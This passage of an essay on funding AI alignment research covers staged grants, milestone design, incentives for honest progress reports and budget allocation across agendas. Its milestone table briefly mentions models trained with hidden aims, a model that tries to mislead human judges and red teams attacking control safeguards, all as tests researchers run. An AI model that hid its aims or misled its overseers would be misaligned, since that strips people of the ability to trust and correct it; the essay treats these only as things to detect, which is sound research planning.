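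Team A could meet an early milestone by improving an existing detector by a few percentage points, although the funder wanted a new one. Avoiding this seems to conflict with stopping projects that miss their milestones. The funder can do both by ending the project when the evidence is bad while giving the team time and money to move to something else.

### A soft first deadline and a hard second one

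*Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) studies a project that needs two breakthroughs. Everyone can see the second, which completes the project, but only the researcher knows when the first has happened. The funder also can't tell whether the researcher is spending the money on the project.

A single final deadline works badly here. A researcher who still lacks the first breakthrough late in the project has little hope of finishing and stops trying. If the funder instead cuts off everyone who reports no progress by a certain date, researchers will falsely report progress. The best contract in the model works like this:

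1. The funder guarantees money up to a soft deadline.
2. A researcher who then reports the first breakthrough gets a short, hard deadline for finishing.
3. A researcher who reports no breakthrough goes on probation, during which the funder may end the project at any time, at random.
4. A researcher who makes the breakthrough during probation reports it and gets the same short period to finish.

A researcher gains nothing by falsely reporting the first breakthrough, because the report replaces an open-ended probation with a short deadline by which the researcher would have to make both breakthroughs. A researcher who has made the first breakthrough would rather report it than risk cancellation.

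Few charities would want to cancel grants at random. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues find that a sponsor that can't commit to particular odds of cancelling does best to give the project more time and money, even though the project is then worth less to the sponsor. Vague rules may substitute for random cancellation. Green and Taylor point out that the NIH tells grantees with extremely late progress reports that they "risk losing funding", without saying when.

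Green and Taylor assume that the project can succeed, whereas an alignment agenda may rest on a false theory. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Moroni in which a researcher who works without success grows steadily more pessimistic. Raising the reward over time to keep such a person going would lead researchers to put off the work until the reward was higher. The best contract has a deadline and a constant reward. A funder should therefore not offer a struggling team a larger follow-on grant than at the start.

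The funder could give Team C a soft deadline for proving its main lemma, which might take six months or two years. Once the team has the proof, the funder could set a hard deadline for showing that the result covers a realistic AI system. A proof that outsiders can check removes much of the hidden information in the model, so the funder could allow more time while requiring stronger evidence.

### Letting teams choose their terms

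A funder can offer a team a choice of contracts to learn how feasible the team thinks its project is. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Halac and colleagues in which the researcher knows more than the funder about feasibility, and the funder infers what the researcher knows from the grant design the researcher picks from a menu.

In an example with invented figures, Team A can take $2.5 million outright, or $1 million now and another $4 million if its method passes an independent test. If the team believes it has a 60% chance of passing, it expects $3.4 million from the staged offer (1 + 0.6 × 4) and chooses that. If it privately believes the chance is 20%, it expects only $1.8 million, so it takes the outright grant. The two offers are worth the same at a 37.5% chance. A team that believes 20% can still write "60%" in its proposal, but choosing the staged offer to match would lower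 its expected funding by $700,000.

The choice shows only what the team believes, so sincere optimists will take the staged offer and often fail. Confident researchers with families to support may take the outright grant because the money is certain. The funder also gives $2.5 million to teams that have just shown doubt about their method, which makes sense only if the grant pays for a more modest project that is worth funding on its own. And if good theoretical work often misses early tests, Team C would sensibly choose the outright grant even if its theory were right.

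### Dressed-up results

The larger the next payment, the more a team gains by making interim results look good. Francesca Cornelli and Oved Yosha analysed this problem for venture capital in 2003. If an investor may pull out after the first stage, the entrepreneur has a reason to improve the short-term figures at the expense of the business. Cornelli and Yosha propose that the investor hold debt it can convert into shares. Flattering figures then make the investor more likely to convert, which would leave the entrepreneur with a smaller share of the company.

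A grant has no equivalent, so an alignment funder has to make the results themselves harder to inflate. People often misreport their own progress. In a 2006 survey of software practitioners that Green and Taylor cite, 86% had come across false reports, most often in estimates and status updates. An alignment team can achieve much the same effect without lying, by tuning its method to the test, reporting the best of twenty runs, or choosing a weak method for comparison.

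### What happens when funders are patient

The best-known evidence on forgiving grants is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute study mentioned earlier, in which Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared the institute's investigators with scientists who relied on NIH funding. They concluded, as Manso summarises it, that long horizons and tolerance for early failure encourage creative science. But the institute chooses people who already stand out, so it is hard to isolate the effect of its funding terms.

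A laboratory experiment by Manso and a colleague avoids that problem because the experimenters set the terms. People explored more, and were more likely to discover a new business strategy, when the pay scheme allowed for early failure and rewarded later success than when they received a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. The threat of termination could undermine these benefits, but a guaranteed payment on termination reduced the damage. However, the subjects were playing a short business game, which is very different from doing years of research.

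Evidence from companies fits the same pattern. Manso cites Tian and Wang, who found that companies backed by failure-tolerant venture capitalists were significantly more innovative, though patient investors may simply pick more innovative companies. He also cites Seru, who found that managers in conglomerates avoid novel projects when headquarters may move their resources elsewhere. Funders that plan to shift money between agendas after every review could discourage novel research in the same way.

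According to Carnehl and colleagues, Myers and Tham surveyed American professors and found that longer grants encourage riskier projects only among researchers with long-term job security. Larger grants mostly led researchers to put more into existing projects instead of starting new ones. Many alignment researchers work at young nonprofits without anything like tenure, so a three-year grant may encourage less risk-taking there than at a university.

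Funders can also manage projects closely after the award. Carnehl and colleagues point to ARPA-E, the US government's agency for risky energy research, where Goldstein and Kearney documented how extensively staff were involved in ongoing projects. Such involvement requires people who understand the work and have time for it, and both expertise and time are scarce in alignment.

### Three alignment programmes

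Alignment funders use stages in very different ways. In July 2026, Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before and led by Geoffrey Irving, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls it the funder's largest AI safety grant to date. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base and the other $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs".

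That condition protects Coefficient from paying for researchers who never arrive or computers that nobody needs, but it doesn't test whether the research works. Resolution could hire everyone it wants, need all the computing power, discover that its approach is hopeless and still satisfy the condition. Also, two-thirds of the money is in the base, so Coefficient could save relatively little by stopping.

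There is a reasonable case for this structure. Resolution wants to put rigorous alignment research on a more equal footing with the AI companies, and believes superintelligence may arrive within a few years. It would struggle to recruit people from those companies if it could promise only six months' pay. One of its stated aims is to find evidence of why alignment is hard, so a negative result would count as an achievement. Funders may judge its results mainly at the next round, because Resolution plans to raise larger sums from several of them once it has demonstrated success with partly automated research.

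Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) split its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme into more distinct stages. The original aim was a "gatekeeper" that would use mathematical models and proofs to check whether other AI systems' actions were safe. *Safeguarded AI* (2024), an ARIA call for proposals, offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for pilots in fields such as energy and transport. ARIA planned to give two to four teams about £8 million more.

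For the machine-learning research, ARIA first paid for planning. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to spend three and a half months writing detailed proposals. One organisation would then receive £18 million if it also had pledges of at least £3.6 million from elsewhere, though ARIA reserved the right to choose nobody. The planning stage tested a team's plan and its ability to build a secure organisation, but it wasn't designed to produce evidence that the research would work.

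ARIA never awarded the £18 million. David Dalrymple, then the programme director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had advanced faster than expected. General-purpose models seemed likely to acquire many of the needed capabilities anyway, so a specialist team was worth much less. The agency moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, adds in an updated plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

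ARIA also dropped the second stage of the pilots, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. It let the existing pilots run to their scheduled end, considered extending a few exceptional ones, and left the contracts for the mathematical tools unchanged.

No team had missed a milestone, so a contract that allowed ARIA to stop only after bad results would have tied up £18 million in work it no longer thought necessary. Funders should therefore write down the assumptions behind a grant, such as "general-purpose models will not be able to do this by 2027", and review them along with the results. Because applicants had prepared bids for an award that ARIA withdrew, a funder that wants this freedom should cover the cost of preparing a late-stage bid.

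Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for founders, offers three sizes of grant. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets them out:

| Stage | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9–18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18–36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | not fixed |

Founders can ask for their next grant before the current one ends. A team that has tried several ideas and made progress with one could apply for seed funding within three months. This is quicker than a fixed schedule and lets founders abandon a bad idea without breaking an agreement.

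The page doesn't list results that a team must achieve to advance to the next stage. That may be unavoidable when the ideas are so varied, and Coefficient Giving acknowledges that founders will have few signs of whether their work is succeeding. But a team moving from pre-seed to seed might receive ten times as much money, so it has a strong reason to overstate three months of promising results. The funder could reduce that temptation by agreeing on one test with each team when making the first grant.

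### Writing a milestone

A milestone is useful only if some result would change what the funder does. Before signing, the funder can write down what it would do after a pass, a miss and an unclear result, and check that at least two of these decisions differ.

The milestone should test whatever is most likely to make the agenda fail, and good projects should pass it much more often than bad ones. In the worked example, passing the informative test more than tripled a project's estimated chance of success, while passing the gamed test barely changed it. "Publish two papers" and "hire four researchers" are probably closer to the gamed test, because a team with a hopeless theory can do both.

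The right test depends on the type of research. These examples are invented, and the thresholds would need adjusting to each project:

| Agenda | Early decisive test | Result that justifies the next tranche | Result that would end the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Outsiders train hidden aims into ten models, and the team looks for them | The team finds at least seven, with few false alarms | Simpler methods find as many at lower cost |
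| Scalable oversight | Non-experts judge hard answers with the method's help, while a model tries to mislead them | Their accuracy rises by at least 15 points | Help from the misleading model leaves them no better than guessing |
| Control | An independent team attacks the safeguards | The safeguards stop 95% of attacks without blocking much useful work | Attackers get through after every repair |
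| Theory | The team tries to prove a lemma that the whole approach needs | Outsiders confirm the proof | Someone finds a counterexample that the team can't work around |

In each case, the funder should have someone other than the team choose the test cases and keep them secret until the team has fixed its method. The contract should also name the simpler method that the team's method will be compared with. Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders were informative largely because the team compared the autoencoders with a simple probe.

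A result in the wide gap between the last two columns, such as a detector that finds five hidden aims out of ten or a lemma that remains unproved, is a reason to talk to the team and perhaps extend the deadline. For theoretical work, a counterexample is much stronger evidence than a missed date, so the funder should base a strict stop rule on the counterexample alone. If the lemma is still open, Team C could explain which approaches failed and why, and an expert could judge whether the obstacle looks permanent.

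Kim (2025) shows that dividing a project into two parts lets a funder verify the first part, but that the fixed order can be inefficient when it would be better to attack the whole problem directly. A team that finds a better route should be able to propose a different test, as long as it does so before seeing the results of the original test.

### Paying for negative results

Few teams will promptly report a failure if doing so ends everyone's salary, so the funder can offer a final payment for a well-documented negative result. In the worked case, 73% of projects miss the milestone, so paying $300,000 to each one that misses would cost $219,000 on average. This would reduce the net gain from $3.59 million to $3.37 million, still well above the $1.97 million that the funder gets when teams game the test.

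The payment won't make teams honest by itself, because the next tranche is worth $3 million. It has to be combined with an independent test that teams are unlikely to pass by faking results. It also needs conditions, or people will apply with hopeless projects to collect it. The team should hand over its code, data and a list of every run, in enough detail for somebody else to repeat the work, and explain which claims in the original theory now look false.

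*Designing Deadlines* (Madsen, 2022) models an expert who advises on a project of uncertain length and wants the job to last. The best contract combines a deadline with payments that shrink as the deadline approaches. An alignment funder could similarly make the final payment larger when a team stops early. The difference should be modest, since a team that can earn much more by giving up in the first month may not give a difficult idea a fair trial.

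### Job security and the cost of reviews

Paying in stages shifts some of the funder's risk onto employees. A researcher with an offer from an AI company may refuse a job that could disappear in nine months, and those already on the project may start looking elsewhere as the review approaches. In the worked case, if insecurity drove away enough good people to lower the chance of success from 10% to below about 7%, the funder would do better to pay everything at once.

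The funder can reduce the damage at moderate cost by making its decision several months before the money runs out and guaranteeing salaries for a notice period if it stops funding. The $300,000 payment for a negative result could cover some of those salaries.

Reviews also cost money and take up scarce expert time. In the worked case, stopping adds $1.59 million to the net gain, so a $100,000 review is easily worth it. For a $200,000 grant with the same odds and proportionally smaller stakes, stopping adds only about $80,000, so the same review would cost more than it saved. Small grants should therefore have at most one simple check, usually when the team asks for more money.

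ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects, illustrates what frequent reviews require. Teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building, one in which an independent group attacks the result, and one for review and choosing the next target. Testing and review take up a quarter of each cycle, and ARIA expects to pay the attackers £2–3 million. Spending that much time and money is reasonable when a week of attacks can make software fail. But a theorist who had to show a result every eight weeks would probably choose very small problems.

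Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Ball and Knoepfle in which a funder decides when to pay for inspections of a researcher's work. Fixed intervals are best when effort makes a success more likely, and random inspections are best when effort prevents a breakdown. An alignment funder could therefore announce the dates of its research reviews but make surprise checks on whether a team is keeping a dangerous model secure.

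### Faster first tests with AI

AI tools can make paying in stages more attractive by letting teams run the first test earlier. Suppose the team in the worked case could run the same test for $250,000 instead of $1 million, while the whole project still cost $4 million. The net gain from paying in stages would rise from $3.59 million to $4.14 million, because the funder would spend less on bad projects before stopping them.

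The change may be greatest for theory. Resolution argues that AI systems can now make substantial theoretical progress, and that theory offers more ways to check what is true than experiments aimed at a higher score. ARIA cites an older verification project that took about 27 person-years to verify 9,300 lines of code. It contrasts such projects with a benchmark on which language models wrote verified programs for 82% of tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. A small proof-checking program can confirm a proof whether a person or an AI found it.

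This could make early milestones fairer to Team C. If its researchers can try many routes to a lemma in weeks, a good theory should pass much more often than the 40% in the worked case, and a missed milestone would be better evidence against it. But a checked proof shows only that the lemma is true, not that it describes real AI systems. ARIA pays for attackers partly because a program can match its formal specification and still be unsafe if the specification leaves something out. C's next milestone should therefore test the assumptions connecting its theory to real models.

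Faster tools also make it easier for teams to game experiments. Team A could have AI agents try thousands of variations until one does well on a known test. This would raise the pass rate of bad projects as well as good ones. The funder needs fresh test cases each time and should limit the number of attempts. A first test on this year's model provides inexpensive evidence, but if a much more capable model appears before the second tranche, the funder should pay to repeat the test on that model before paying for anything else.

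## Dividing the budget and keeping neglected approaches funded

So far the funder with $10 million has picked two of three teams and given each the $5 million it asked for. Most teams could also work with a smaller or larger grant, so the funder could instead divide the money among all three agendas.

### Equal marginal returns

The standard rule in economics is to give each dollar to the agenda that would gain most from it, and to stop when the next dollar would do equal good everywhere. The agenda that does the most good per dollar on average may not be the best use of the next dollar, because its researchers may already have most of the money they can use well.

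To apply the rule, the funder must assume a rate at which returns diminish. Suppose the benefit from an agenda is its value *v* times the square root of the money *x* spent on it, so that four times the money does twice as much good. The next dollar then adds *v* / (2√*x*). When this amount is equal for all agendas, √*x* is proportional to *v*, so each agenda's share of the budget is proportional to the square of its value. The table applies this to the invented claims and corrected values from the earlier example.

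| Values used (A, B, C) | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' claims (60, 70, 75) | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Corrected values (32.5, 27, 35) | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Corrected values with too narrow a spread for C (32.5, 27, 16.9) | 51% | 35% | 14% |

Correcting the claims moves about a tenth of the budget from B to A and hardly changes C's share. But if the funder wrongly assumes that theoretical projects differ from one another as little as experimental ones do, C loses two-thirds of its money.

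When returns diminish as quickly as they do here, leaving out a worthwhile agenda loses much more of the possible benefit than getting the proportions slightly wrong. If the corrected values in the second row are right, an equal three-way split loses less than 1% of that benefit, and the shares in the last row lose about 5%. Funding only A and C, at $5 million each, loses 13%, and giving everything to C loses 36%.

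But nobody has measured how quickly returns diminish in alignment research, and C's share depends heavily on that rate. If benefit grows with *x* to the power *a*, shares are proportional to *v* to the power 1/(1 − *a*).

| How benefit grows with money | C's share, corrected value 35 | C's share, corrected value 16.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same amount | 37% | 22% |
| Square root (*a* = 0.5) | 41% | 14% |
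| *a* = 0.75 | 48% | 5% |
| In proportion to money (*a* = 1) | 100% | 0% |

All these curves assume that an agenda can use its first dollar. But a theoretical team may achieve little until it can pay three people who understand the problem, and after that it may find nobody else to hire. The funder should ask each team what it would do with half the money and with twice as much, and check the answers with someone who knows which researchers are available.

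### What other funders already pay for

Suppose that other funders already spend $10 million on A, $20 million on B and nothing on C. The rule applies to total spending from all funders. An extra dollar achieves most in C until C has about $11.6 million, so the funder's whole $10 million should go to C. With the narrow spread, A gets $5.7 million and C gets $4.3 million. Even a funder that is pessimistic about C should give it 43% of the money, compared with 14% if there were no other funders.

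This is the main economic argument for supporting neglected approaches, but the square root probably exaggerates it. An agenda that hardly anyone works on can't spend $10 million well in a year. If C could use only $4 million, the funder should give the other $6 million to A or save it.

The rule also fails if several funders follow it without telling one another. Five funders with $10 million each might all notice that C has no funding and give it $50 million between them. Under the formula, C would get only $32 million and A the other $18 million. Funders can avoid this by sharing their planned amounts before they commit.

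### Spending to learn

A funder may also want to support an agenda because the results will improve later funding decisions. Spending on uncertain options to learn about them is called exploration.

The corrected values of A and C are close, at 32.5 and 35 points, but the estimate for C is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 17.7 points compared with 7.1 for A. Suppose the funder has one $5 million grant left and could first pay for a study that reveals one team's true value. Without a study, it would choose C and expect 35 points. If it knew C's true value, it would switch to A whenever C was worth less than 32.5, and would get 40.9 points on average, a gain of 5.9. Knowing A's true value would raise the average only to 36.7, a gain of 1.7.

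Since $5 million buys 35 points, a perfect study of C would be worth up to about $840,000. A real study would be less accurate and so worth less, unless the results also helped the funder divide later budgets.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is one simple statistical rule for exploring. The funder draws a random value for each agenda from the range it considers plausible, funds the agenda with the highest draw, and updates its beliefs when results arrive. C beats A in 55% of draws, but in only 9% with the narrow spread. A funder that dislikes choosing at random could divide the money roughly in proportion to how often each agenda has the highest draw.

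Another method is to add an optimism bonus, such as one standard deviation, to each estimate. A then scores 39.6, B 35.9 and C 52.7. If C's first results are disappointing, its estimate falls, and its bonus shrinks because the funder is less uncertain.

The bonus must depend on the funder's own uncertainty. Suppose A and B each describe a best case of 100 points, and C describes one of 500. If the funder instead added a tenth of those figures, the scores would be 42.5 for A, 37 for B and 85 for C. B could then raise its score to 127 and move from last place to first, without any new evidence, by rewriting its proposal to describe a best case of 1,000 points.

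Science funders that ask for "transformative" research also tempt applicants to exaggerate. The Good Science Project's *Three thoughts on "high-risk" research* quotes a survey respondent, Lauri Oksanen, who expected such requests to produce "self-bragging and a soup of fashionable terms". Another respondent compared the statements applicants write to an essay contest. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they are consistent with applicants' incentives.

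Applicants can also exploit a bonus for uncertainty by being vague. A team with disappointing pilot runs might leave them out so that the funder stays unsure. The funder should judge how much is still unknown after the team has answered the funder's questions, and treat a refusal to share existing results as a sign that they are disappointing.

Exploration rules work best when feedback is quick and decisions are frequent, as when a company tests versions of a web page on thousands of visitors. Research is much slower. The Good Science Project quotes the Nobel laureate Roger Kornberg, who told Congress that the NIH had supported his group's work for 30 years. An alignment funder that expects transformative AI within five years may see only two or three rounds of results. It should do most of its exploring early, because what it learns in the last round can't guide any later grants.

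Agendas also change while the funder is learning about them. A failed attempt at a proof in 2024 is weaker evidence against C if AI tools have since made such proofs much easier. The funder should become less certain about an agenda as old results become less relevant, and so should occasionally retest agendas it had given up on.

### Whether researchers spread out by themselves

Neglected approaches would need less protection if researchers moved to them on their own. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community often does best when some members work on an approach that most of them consider less promising. If everyone chooses the most promising approach, the last person to join adds almost nothing. Kitcher pointed out that the desire for credit can draw some researchers to other approaches. For instance, if an approach with a 60% chance of success has 20 teams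 sharing the credit, each team can expect a 3% share. A team that joins one other team on an approach with a 15% chance can expect 7.5%.

Michael Strevens, another philosopher, argued in 2003 that science's custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first also helps to divide researchers sensibly among approaches, since repeating a discovery adds little.

The pursuit of credit probably does less to spread researchers across agendas in alignment than in other fields. Popular agendas bring citations and jobs at AI companies whether or not they ever solve the problem, and researchers may never agree on which agenda succeeded. Racing for credit can also make the work worse. Carnehl and colleagues cite research by Hill and Stein, who found that when a project has more potential for recognition, structural biologists finish it faster and do it less well.

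Researchers can also abandon a good approach too early. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher who simulates scientific communities, used the example of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist looked for bacteria in samples from more than 1,000 stomachs and found none, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. In Zollman's simulations, a community whose members all see one another's results is more likely to settle on the wrong approach after an unlucky start. In later simulations by other philosophers, this happened mainly when the approaches were hard to tell apart and evidence was scarce, both of which are largely true of alignment.

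Shahar Avin added a central funder to a simulation of this kind. When there were many possible projects to explore, choosing some at random worked significantly better than relying on peer review. Simulations can show how a field might go wrong, but they can't be used to measure how often this happens in real fields.

### Paying researchers to change topic

The NIH regularly sets money aside for particular topics, which gives some evidence about how easily a funder can get scientists to change topic. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that even a slight change takes substantial funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier draft, which put the cost of a one-standard-deviation change at an extra $1 million a year, or four times the usual funds.

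Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, summarises an early version of the study and gives the same $1 million, but describes it as an award about 65% larger, so the proportion is uncertain. The change is small, and Dinerstein compares it to switching from a vaccine for one virus to a vaccine for another while keeping the same research animal and approach.

Scientists cared much more about how close a topic was to their existing work than about the size of the award. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether they applied as being at the 80th percentile. Dinerstein adds that many grantees returned to their earlier interests when the money ran out.

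The published version of the study has a more encouraging result. Myers estimates that the higher productivity of the scientists who pursue targeted grants may more than offset the grants' extra cost.

Luring Team A's experimentalists into C's theory would therefore be expensive for an alignment funder, and they might not stay. Recruiting people whose work is already close to C's would be cheaper. AISI did something similar when it funded Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford to test a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They hope it will make the results of training easier to predict and steer. Silverstein had already helped to develop the method, so the grant pays for a new application of it. Students who haven't yet chosen a specialism may be cheaper still to attract, though Myers's evidence comes mostly from established scientists.

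### Budgets that follow applications

An agency that funds the same share of applications in every field gives more money to fields with erratic reviewing. Adda and Ottaviani, in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, trace this to researchers' decisions about whether to apply.

An extreme case shows why. Suppose a funder supports 20% of applicants in every field, and reviewers in one field judge its 100 potential applicants perfectly. Anyone outside the top 20 knows they will lose, so they don't apply. With only 20 applications, the field gets four grants, so the bottom 16 drop out too. This continues until nobody applies and the field gets no money. In a field with erratic reviewers, weaker applicants have a chance, so they keep applying, and their applications bring the field money.

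The European Research Council used to give fixed shares of its budget to three broad domains: about 39% to the life sciences, 44% to the physical sciences and engineering, and 17% to the social sciences and humanities. From 2015 it divided the whole budget according to applications. Funding for the social sciences and humanities then rose by 60%, while funding for the life sciences fell by 20%.

Adda and Ottaviani tested whether noisy reviewing explained the change, using 40,156 grades that reviewers had given to applications at Norway's research council. Reviewers agreed most in subjects such as mathematics and astronomy and least in history and cultural studies. A field whose reviewing was one standard deviation noisier gained about 0.4 standard deviations in its share of the budget, or half a percentage point for a field that would otherwise get 4%.

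Grades from reviewers at the European council weren't available, so the study assumes that they disagree about the same subjects as reviewers in Norway. However, the noisier fields were not already gaining applications before the reform, which makes it more likely that the new rule caused the shift.

If an alignment funder divided its money this way, it might give less money to an agenda because outsiders can check its proofs. Those checks would discourage people with hopeless projects from applying, and with fewer applications the agenda would get a smaller budget. A field that cared only about its number of grants would even benefit from choosing bad reviewers.

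Having one panel judge all the agendas together has the opposite effect. When reviewers can judge a field accurately, its best projects stand out and win most of the money. That would help C if the panel included someone who understood its theory. Otherwise, C's reviews would be noisy and its estimates would cluster near the average.

### Where people and money go now

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the best public source on how researchers are spread across agendas. It covers about 70 agendas, and the table gives its estimates for a few of them.

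| Agenda | Aim | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Improve models' behaviour through repeated training | more than 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a model | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Break a model's activity into understandable features | 50–100 |
| Control | Get useful work safely from models that may be hostile | 5–50 |
| Heuristic explanations | Use formal explanations of a model to predict rare, extreme behaviour | 1–10 |
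| Natural abstractions | Explain how AI systems and people form concepts | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Define mathematically what it means for an agent to be aligned | 3 |

These headcounts are rough guesses. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, and some people count towards several agendas. One reader found that an entry listed papers under invented titles, apparently written by a language model. Still, no plausible error would close the gap between an agenda with more than 500 people and one with three.

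The review names funders but gives no funding totals by agenda. The learning-theoretic agenda has three researchers and four funders: Coefficient Giving, ARIA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK AI Security Institute. Its problem may therefore be a shortage of people who can do the mathematics, and a funder might help more by paying to train students than by giving the existing researchers another grant.

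Funders also influence what people work on by publishing their priorities. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to its call for proposals in technical AI safety, lists 21 research areas. It marks some as favourites, which it encourages applicants to choose, and others as facing a higher bar. The favourites include tests of control methods, and experiments with models deliberately trained to misbehave. These areas suit teams that work with current language models, and a team like C would struggle to fit its theory into them.

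When a funder publishes its priorities, applicants can avoid writing proposals that have little chance of being funded. But they also have a reason to describe their existing work in terms of those priorities, so the funder may receive many proposals on its favourite topics without much change in the research.

### Neglected or rightly abandoned

An agenda may have few researchers because it is bad. The more competent people have looked at it, the more their lack of interest counts against it. Suppose that 30% of unusual agendas are worth funding (all these figures are invented). If experts have studied the agendas carefully, perhaps 20% of good ones and 80% of bad ones would have few researchers. An agenda with few researchers would then have about a 10% chance of being good. If hardly anyone has the background to assess them, perhaps 70% of good ones and 90% of bad ones would have few researchers,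 and that chance would be 25%.

The funder should therefore find out why so few people work on an agenda.

| Likely reason | Evidence | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Few qualified people have examined it | No detailed criticism from outsiders | Pay an outside expert to criticise it |
| Researchers met a specific obstacle | A counterexample or repeated failed tests | Fund it only if the team has a plan for the obstacle |
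| The work was too expensive or too slow | Better tools or lower costs since then | Repeat the test that failed |
| Its few researchers lost their funding | Former researchers would return | Make a small grant |

The learning-theoretic agenda and heuristic explanations are both tiny, but Arb Research lists critiques of each by David Matolcsi, so a funder can start from specific objections. Many other agendas have no comparable critiques. Arb's list of agendas known to be inactive has only a couple of entries, although researchers must have given up on far more ideas. People who leave an agenda rarely write down why. Paying them a few thousand dollars to do so would save later funders from repeating old errors or mistaking bad luck for a fatal flaw in the agenda.

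Even a good reason for neglecting an approach can be out of date. A large study found no bacteria in stomachs, but it used a stain that doesn't show the species responsible for many stomach ulcers. A funder should check whether the test that discouraged people from pursuing an approach could have detected success.

### Agendas that fail together

A long list of grants can look diverse while depending on a single assumption. Monitoring a model's written reasoning, for example, works only if that reasoning still reflects what the model is really doing. Many interpretability methods assume that future AI will be built much like today's models.

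Suppose a funder supports five agendas, each with a 20% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. Now suppose all five depend on the same assumption, which has a 40% chance of being true, and each has a 50% chance of success if it is. Each agenda still has a 20% chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 39%.

Adding a sixth agenda that relies on the same assumption as the first five would raise the chance that at least one agenda succeeds by 0.6 percentage points. Adding an unrelated agenda with a 10% chance of success would raise it by 6.1 points. These figures are invented, but they show why a funder that ranks agendas separately will undervalue an unusual one. The formula for equal marginal returns has the same fault because it adds up the benefits of each agenda.

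Arb Research labels many agendas by how difficult they assume alignment will be, from average cases to the worst case. A funder could add labels for other assumptions, such as whether AI will keep its present design and how much time is left, and see how much of its budget depends on each. If 90% of the spending depends on one assumption, an agenda that doesn't rely on that assumption deserves extra weight.

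Having several funders helps only if they disagree. The review lists Coefficient Giving as a funder of about 25 agendas, some under its old name. If the other funders rely on Coefficient's judgment or consult the same experts, they will tend to overlook the same ideas. A new donor would do better to choose advisers who can explain which of Coefficient's decisions they think were wrong than to add 10% to every existing grant, which would leave the overlooked ideas unfunded.

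### Four ways to protect neglected approaches

The simplest protection against misjudging an unfamiliar class of projects is to reserve a share of the budget for it, such as a quarter for agendas with fewer than ten full-time researchers. Suppose the funder uses the narrow spread and would otherwise give C 14% of the $10 million. If the narrow spread is right, raising C's share to 25% loses about 1% of the total benefit. If the wider spread is right, raising it reduces the funder's loss from about 5% to 1.4%.

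Applicants will try to qualify for a reserve by giving popular work new names, so the funder has to decide for itself which approaches are neglected. The funder also needs a minimum standard for projects and the freedom to carry money over, because staff who must spend the whole reserve by December will fund weak projects.

A themed call invites applications on a particular subject. The NIH evidence suggests that it will mostly attract people whose work is already close to that subject, though it can also attract people from neighbouring fields who had never thought of applying. A themed call would suit C if there are many mathematicians with the right background. If only five people understand the problem, the funder should contact them directly.

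Independent regrantors can fund ideas that are too early for either of these. MIT News describes a funding programme whose scouts, scientists such as Kristala Prather of MIT, can each decide alone to support ideas that would have no chance in ordinary peer review. For neglected approaches, the choice of regrantors matters more than the procedure, because ten regrantors who share the funder's views will mostly find the projects its staff would have found.

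A prize pays only for results, so nobody gains by exaggerating in a proposal. The funder could offer $1 million for a proof of C's main lemma or a counterexample to it, and anyone could win, including people it has never heard of. This works only if the funder can define success precisely. As Carnehl and colleagues note, prizes help less than grants when researchers need money before they can start. A theorist with a university salary might attempt the lemma, while an independent team would have to live on savings.

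The four methods can work together. A funder could use part of its reserve to pay for a small themed call, let two regrantors choose the very early projects, and offer a prize for a problem that several teams have been stuck on. After a few years, it should compare the results with those of its ordinary grants, using the same standards, and adjust the size of the reserve accordingly.

### Which mistake costs more

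A funder can reject a project that would have succeeded or support one that fails. Committees tend to worry more about the failures, because everyone can see them, while a good project that never got money usually leaves no trace. IFP's *American science should take a lot more risks* compares science funding to an investment portfolio and criticizes the American system for making it hard for Katalin Karikó to pursue the messenger RNA work that later made Covid vaccines possible. Her case shows how much can be lost when a funder rejects a good project, but not how often this happens, because people rarely write about the rejected ideas that would have failed anyway.

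Funders have more reason to approve projects when money grows faster than the number of good ideas. Arb Research estimates that the field is growing by around 20% a year, while Coefficient Giving planned to give more than twice as much in 2026 as in 2025. Turning down a promising team because its chances are doubtful is a significant loss if the money would otherwise go to another doubtful grant or stay in the bank.

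Suppose that a $1 million project would be worth $10 million if it succeeded. It is worth funding if its chance of success is above 10%, as long as the funder could get $1 million of value from that money elsewhere. If extra money is so plentiful that another $1 million would do only $500,000 of good, the threshold falls to 5%. But if a failed project also does $1 million of harm, the threshold rises to about 14%, even with plentiful money. (All these figures are invented.)

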